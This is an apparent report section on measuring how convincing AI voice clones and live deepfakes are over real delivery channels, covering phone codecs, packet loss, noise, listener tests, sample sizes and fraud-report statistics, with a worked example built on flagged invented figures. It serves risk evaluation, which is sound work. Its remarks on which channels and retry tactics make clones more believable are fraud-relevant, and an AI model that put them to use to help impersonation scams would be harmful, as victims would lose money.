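A fraudster cannot discard the bad parts of a live face-swap, just as they cannot with a live voice clone. The swap also has to stay convincing when the person turns away, touches their face or reacts to something unexpected. Compression can soften a seam around the jaw, but it does little to hide odd behaviour. In *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking*, Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz (2025) built an automatic detector that tracks one such behaviour, where people look during a two-person call. It was right 82% of the time. No published experiment appears to have shown people live face-swaps at different resolutions or bitrates.

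The Hong Kong fraud largely avoided the problem. A recording cannot answer questions at any resolution, and China Daily (2024) reported that the fraudsters kept the deepfakes out of extended exchanges. China Daily reported in August that they sent further payment instructions by instant message after the meeting. The Standard also mentions one-to-one video conferences with Hong Kong staff. If any of those were live, the fraudsters had a working face-swap as well as a recording, but the police descriptions of pre-recorded video don't establish whether any were.

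## How to build the delivery channel into a capability evaluation

Telephone engineers have tested speech over imperfect lines for decades, and someone evaluating AI voices could borrow much of their method. ITU-T, the branch of the International Telecommunication Union that sets telephone standards, set out the basic procedure in P.800, *Methods for Subjective Determination of Transmission Quality*. The version still in force, approved in August 1996, covers lines with circuit noise, background noise, echo, delay, lost frames or low-bitrate coding, and combinations of these.

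### Telephone listening tests

In the most familiar P.800 test, people rate short recordings that have passed through a line, and their ratings are averaged into a mean opinion score (MOS) for that line. *Review of recent standardization activities in speech quality of experience* (Möller and Köster, 2017) describes several variations. Listeners may compare a degraded clip with a clean one, or hold a conversation over the line and rate it afterwards. Engineers can add clips with known amounts of artificial noise as fixed points for comparison. ITU-T also prescribes labels for the scores, so that a reader can tell whether a 4 came from a narrowband or a wideband test. Its companion document on codecs, P.830 (ITU-T, 1996), has separate sections on the codec, the reference conditions, the receiving equipment and the electrical noise.

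These scores are quality ratings, so they don't measure whether anyone believes the caller. An evaluator should therefore specify the phone line as carefully as ITU-T does, but ask listeners whether the voice is real.

Engineers have put synthetic speech through such tests too. *Estimating the quality of synthesized and natural speech transmitted through telephone networks*, a 2008 paper, reports three experiments in which listeners rated both kinds of speech over various phone channels. ETSI's *Quality Assessment of Synthesized Speech* (2012), from the European telecommunications standards body, compares the two under the same codecs and packet losses. Both studies were about quality, but a deception test also needs to put synthetic and natural speech through the same channels. ETSI also warns that PESQ and two other standard programs for predicting listeners' ratings had not been validated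 on synthetic speech. The warning applies to the PESQ scores given earlier for phone codecs, because half of those clips were synthetic.

P.85, ITU-T's method for synthetic voices, partly addresses the problem of warned listeners. According to Möller and Köster, its listeners' main task is to find information in what the voice says, and rating the voice comes second. This directs their attention much as real use would. Počta and Holub (2011) note that when a phone line also degrades the speech, researchers often split the two tasks between separate sessions or use an ordinary P.800 test. Neither change would suit a deception test, because listeners who only have to rate the voice will concentrate on how it sounds.

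### What RVCBench measures

*RVCBench* is closer to what an evaluator needs because it uses current voice clones, from 18 open-source systems. It passes them through seven fixed conditions: MP3 and AAC at 32 and 64 kbit/s, Opus at 16 and 24 kbit/s, and a simulated narrowband phone line. Its automatic measures include mel-cepstral distortion, which measures how much the channel changes a clone's spectrum, and STOI, which estimates how intelligible the speech remains. The phone line changed the spectrum most, and some systems' clones changed more than others'.

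These results could help an evaluator choose which conditions to include in a listening test. But a codec that worsens the distortion score may also help a fraudster, for example by removing a faint buzz that would give a clone away. The benchmark also cannot fully separate the effect of a codec from that of its bitrate, because Opus never runs at the same bitrate as the other two codecs.

*RVCBench* also tests detectors, but only on clips that have not passed through any of the seven conditions. For each system, it ran nine detectors on 300 genuine recordings and 300 clones. The median equal error rate (EER) ranged from 0.7% for OZSpeech to 41.3% for Qwen3-TTS. These rates roughly indicate how much evidence each system leaves in clean audio for software to detect. Podonos' telephone tracks include the effects of a phone line, but they also test only detectors.

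### Choosing channels from a threat

The evaluator first writes a description of the threat, including whom the fraudster imitates and how the fake reaches the victim. Suppose a criminal clones a finance director's voice from a conference talk and phones an accounts clerk, who answers on a mobile in a busy office. To reproduce this call, the evaluator needs a mobile codec, office noise and a handset. If the threat is a fake celebrity promoting an investment on social media, the evaluator instead needs the platform's video compression and a small screen.

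Each channel also needs exact settings, because a label such as "5% packet loss" can describe very different calls. ETSI distinguishes losses that strike packets independently from losses that come in bursts, as they typically do on real networks. In the usual model of bursts, p is the probability of losing a packet when the previous one arrived, and q is the probability of receiving a packet when the previous one went missing. Then

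average loss = p/(p + q) and average burst length = 1/q.

With p at 1.3% and q at 25%, the line loses about 5% of packets, in bursts of four on average. If each packet holds 20 milliseconds of speech, a typical burst removes 80 milliseconds, which is enough to lose a consonant. Independent losses at the same rate mostly remove single packets, which the decoder can often hide.

The listener's equipment is also part of the channel. ITU-T's *Subjective evaluation of speech quality with a crowdsourcing approach* (P.808) gives guidance on tests that people take in their own surroundings and on their own devices. ITU-T regards these tests as a complement to laboratory tests. They are an affordable way to reach hundreds of listeners, but someone who hears a simulated phone call over good headphones is not hearing what a fraud victim would. The evaluator could ask participants to hold a phone to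 their ear, or could call them.

### Treating genuine and fake speech alike

Genuine and fake clips should go through the same codec, noise and packet loss, at the same loudness and in random order. A simulated line makes this easy to repeat. A real call also includes the phone's noise suppression and the network conditions at that moment, so an evaluator who uses real calls should save a recording of what arrives.

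Suppose the criminal would play the clone through a loudspeaker, while the real finance director speaks directly into a phone. The evaluator then needs four sets of clips, with the real voice and the clone each sent both directly and through the loudspeaker. Comparing the two voices on the same route isolates the effect of cloning. Comparing the real voice on both routes shows how suspicious the loudspeaker makes people, which the WhatsApp experiment could not establish. Comparing the real voice sent directly with the clone sent through the loudspeaker represents the actual fraud.

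### Choosing systems and clips

In earlier sections, the channel had its largest effect on mediocre fakes, so an evaluation that covers only the best system may miss that effect. Evaluators should also test a free open-source cloner, a cheap commercial service and a system that works in real time, since many criminals would use these. The real-time system should be tested in live conversation as well as with clips. P.804 (ITU-T, 2017) describes how people can rate a whole phone conversation, with separate scores for listening, speaking and interaction. An evaluator could use the same conversation format and ask afterwards whether the other party was human.

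The evaluator should clone the voice from the kind of recording a criminal would have. In the *RVCBench* tests, background noise in the recording made many systems' clones worse, so a clean studio sample would overstate what a criminal with only a noisy video could do. Extending the recording beyond about 8 to 12 seconds brought little further improvement. The script also matters. In ratings by Google's Gemini, the clones generally matched the emotion of the text less well on robocall scripts than on ordinary sentences, even though scam scripts usually call for obvious urgency or fear.

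For a live call, the evaluator should generate each sentence once and draw clips at random from everything the system produced, glitches included. A voicemail allows retries. If 30% of a system's outputs contained an audible glitch, five attempts would yield at least one clean version 99.8% of the time. For voicemail, the evaluator can therefore choose the best of five attempts under a stated rule, and should report that result separately from the random-clip result.

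### What to report for each channel

An evaluation should report four figures for each channel: the share of fakes that people accept as genuine, the share of genuine speech that they accept as genuine, sensitivity (d') and response bias (c).

The evaluator should correct rates of 0% or 100% and state the method, since the d' of 7.0 reported in the deepfake video study depended on such a correction. A common method is to add 0.5 to the number of "real" answers and 1 to the number of trials before calculating the rates, so 0 out of 50 becomes about 1%. The evaluator should apply this to every condition and publish the raw counts.

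Every round of testing should reuse the same few old clips, both genuine and fake, to show whether listeners have become more suspicious. These clips would serve as a reference, as clips with known noise do in telephone tests.

### Unwarned listeners and what they do

A separate group should hear the fakes without a warning, as in the quiz by Malinka and colleagues. Each person can give only one useful answer, because asking whether a voice seemed odd warns them. Another unwarned group should hear genuine speech over the same line. In the study by Lewis and colleagues, about a third of a similar control group reported something odd. To detect a rise from 33% to 43%, an evaluator would need about 370 people per group, roughly the size of the groups in that study.

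Measuring what people do takes more care. Participants might work a simulated shift at a fictional company and receive a call asking for an invented access code. The researchers would randomly assign the voice (real or cloned) and the line (clean or poor), then count how many people give up the code. An ethics board should approve the plan, and nobody should risk real money or passwords. The researchers should explain the deception afterwards and let people withdraw their data. Imitating a participant's relative would be far more realistic but much harder to justify.

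The useful comparison is between how much a poor line changes compliance with the clone and how much it changes compliance with the real voice. With compliance around 25%, detecting a ten-point difference between the two changes takes about 590 people in each of the four groups, so a developer could reserve this experiment for one or two channels where the listening test had found a large effect.

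### A worked example

The example below evaluates one weak system over four channels. The rates for fakes on clean audio, over GSM and in noise are close to those for the weaker synthesisers in the 2021 listening test. An asterisk marks each invented figure.

| Channel | Share of use | Fakes judged real | Genuine speech judged real | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 20%* | 20% | 80% | 1.7 | 0.0 |
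| GSM | 40%* | 45% | 70%* | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Noise | 30%* | 45% | 90% | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| Failing video call | 10%* | 10%* | 40%* | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Weighting each acceptance rate by the channel's share of use gives

0.2 × 20% + 0.4 × 45% + 0.3 × 45% + 0.1 × 10% = 36.5%.

Suppose a developer adds safeguards once people accept more than 30% of a system's fakes (another invented figure). People accept 20% of the fakes on clean audio, which is below the threshold, but more than 30% over this mix of channels. The weighted acceptance rate for genuine speech is 75%, so people would also disbelieve one real caller in four, compared with one in five on clean audio.

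Fakes are accepted at the same rate over GSM and in noise, but for different main reasons. Over GSM, the main cause is lost sensitivity, meaning a reduced ability to tell fake from real. In noise, it is a shift in bias, meaning a change in the overall tendency to answer "real" or "fake".

Whether the system passes depends heavily on the invented shares of use. If failing video calls stay at 10% of use, the weighted rate exceeds 30% only when GSM and noisy calls together make up more than 44%. If they make up 40% and clean lines the remaining 50%, the rate is 29% and the system passes.

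### How many judgements the test needs

To detect a rise in the acceptance rate from p₁ on clean audio to p₂ over a channel, each condition needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent judgements of fakes. The two constants correspond to a 5% two-sided significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. For a rise from 20% to 30%, n is about 290. A rise to 45% needs only about 50, while a rise to 25% needs almost 1,100. An evaluator who compares three channels with clean audio has three chances of a false alarm, and correcting for this raises 290 to about 390.

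With 290 judgements per channel, the weighted rate in the example would have a margin of error of about three points. The measured result would then be clearly above 30%, provided the shares were right.

Judgements are rarely independent, though. Someone who trusts one clip tends to trust the next, and a convincing clip convinces many people. If m judgements share a listener or a clip, and ρ is the correlation between them, n judgements carry about as much information as

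n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose each listener hears ten fakes in a condition and ρ is 0.1. The evaluator then needs about 550 judgements, from 55 people, to match 290 independent ones.

Reusing clips can reduce the effective sample size much more. In the 2021 test, 165 people apparently heard the same two clips in each condition, giving 330 judgements before exclusions. If ρ was also 0.1 for judgements of the same clip, those 330 provided only as much information as 19 independent ones. A test with many different sentences and speakers is therefore better than one that plays a few clips to many people. Genuine speech needs a similar number of judgements, but the same set can be used for every system in the evaluation.

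### Fraud data by contact method

The real share of fraud that arrives through each channel would have to come from records of how fraud reaches people, such as the millions of fraud reports the US Federal Trade Commission collects each year. Text messages were the most common contact method in the 2025 reports and social media was the most costly, according to the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). In an April 2026 FTC analysis of only the reports in which someone had lost money, 31% began on a website or app, 28% on social media, 11% with a phone call, 10% by email and 7% by text.

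Other complaint collections give different shares. The National Consumers League's *Top Scams of 2025* (2026) analysed 1,376 complaints, which the League says are not nationally representative. Phone calls started 26% of them and internet platforms other than email 48%, according to the League's announcement, *New Report*. An evaluator who used the League's share for phone calls instead of the FTC's would give them more than twice the weight.

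Neither source gives the number of these scams that used AI. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts complaints involving AI, a first for that series according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. But the report sorts them by type of crime rather than by contact method. Investment scams made up $632 million, or 71% of the losses. Business email fraud made up another $30 million, and that category can include AI-written messages and cloned voices. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to "distress" scams, in which a caller may clone the voice of a relative in trouble.

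Going by these figures, an evaluation weighted by money lost would give very little weight to phone calls that clone a relative's voice and a great deal of weight to fake investment promoters. The figures are rough because the FBI thinks many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. A good clone could be missing from the AI figures because the victim never recognised it as one. Most victims also don't report fraud. The FTC cites a study in which only 4.8% of people who had experienced mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau.

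Weighting each channel's acceptance rate by its share of reported losses also counts believability twice, because a channel on which scams are unusually believable produces more losses. The weights should instead reflect the number of attempts on each channel, including those that fail, but nobody systematically collects these counts for AI voices.

Contact method also records only how a scam began. The FBI describes cryptocurrency scams that start with a text message, an advertisement or a dating app and soon move to a messaging platform, where the victim might hear a voice for the first time. A category such as "phone call" also doesn't identify the codec, so an evaluator would need traffic data from phone companies. Until better figures exist, evaluators should report results under several plausible sets of channel shares and state at what point the verdict changes.

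### Objections

Five codecs, three noise levels, three rates of packet loss and four handsets make 180 combinations, so testing one system on all of them at 290 judgements each would take more than 52,000 judgements. An evaluator can use the written threat to rule out most combinations and test a few conditions that represent the rest, such as a narrowband mobile call, a wideband call, background noise and heavy packet loss. A combination that is common in practice needs its own test, since the effect of noise followed by a codec may differ from the sum of their separate effects.

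Results will also become outdated as phone companies retire old codecs and criminals change their habits. According to the FTC, email was the most common contact method in fraud reports in 2023 and 2024, but text messages overtook it in 2025. Publishing the acceptance rate for each channel alongside the weighted average lets anyone update the average with new channel shares without repeating the experiment. Only a new codec or generator then requires more listening tests.

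A stronger objection is that channel tests may soon be pointless for the best clones, because they contain little evidence of fakery for a channel to hide. If a developer's threshold is 30%, a system that reaches 80% in the clean test needs safeguards whatever its result over GSM. It makes sense to run the clean test first and spend most of the channel-testing money on systems that stay below the threshold, which will often be the cheap and real-time ones. The best clones still need some channel testing if the evaluator wants to estimate actual harm, because their acceptance rate depends so much on listeners' bias. A bank would also want to know how many genuine customers its staff would turn away.

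The weighted average can understate the risk because criminals can choose the channel. The average in the example is 36.5%, but a fraudster who always used GSM or background noise would sound real 45% of the time. Averages can also hide differences between age groups. Social media was the costliest contact method for every age group under 80 in the FTC's figures, but people aged 80 and over lost more money through phone calls. An evaluation should therefore report the worst channel as well as the average, and use separate channel shares for groups that criminals reach in different ways. The highest of several measured rates tends to be too high by chance. If four channels were equally bad and each had 290 judgements, it would be too high by about three percentage points, so the evaluator should test the worst channel again with new listeners and new clips.
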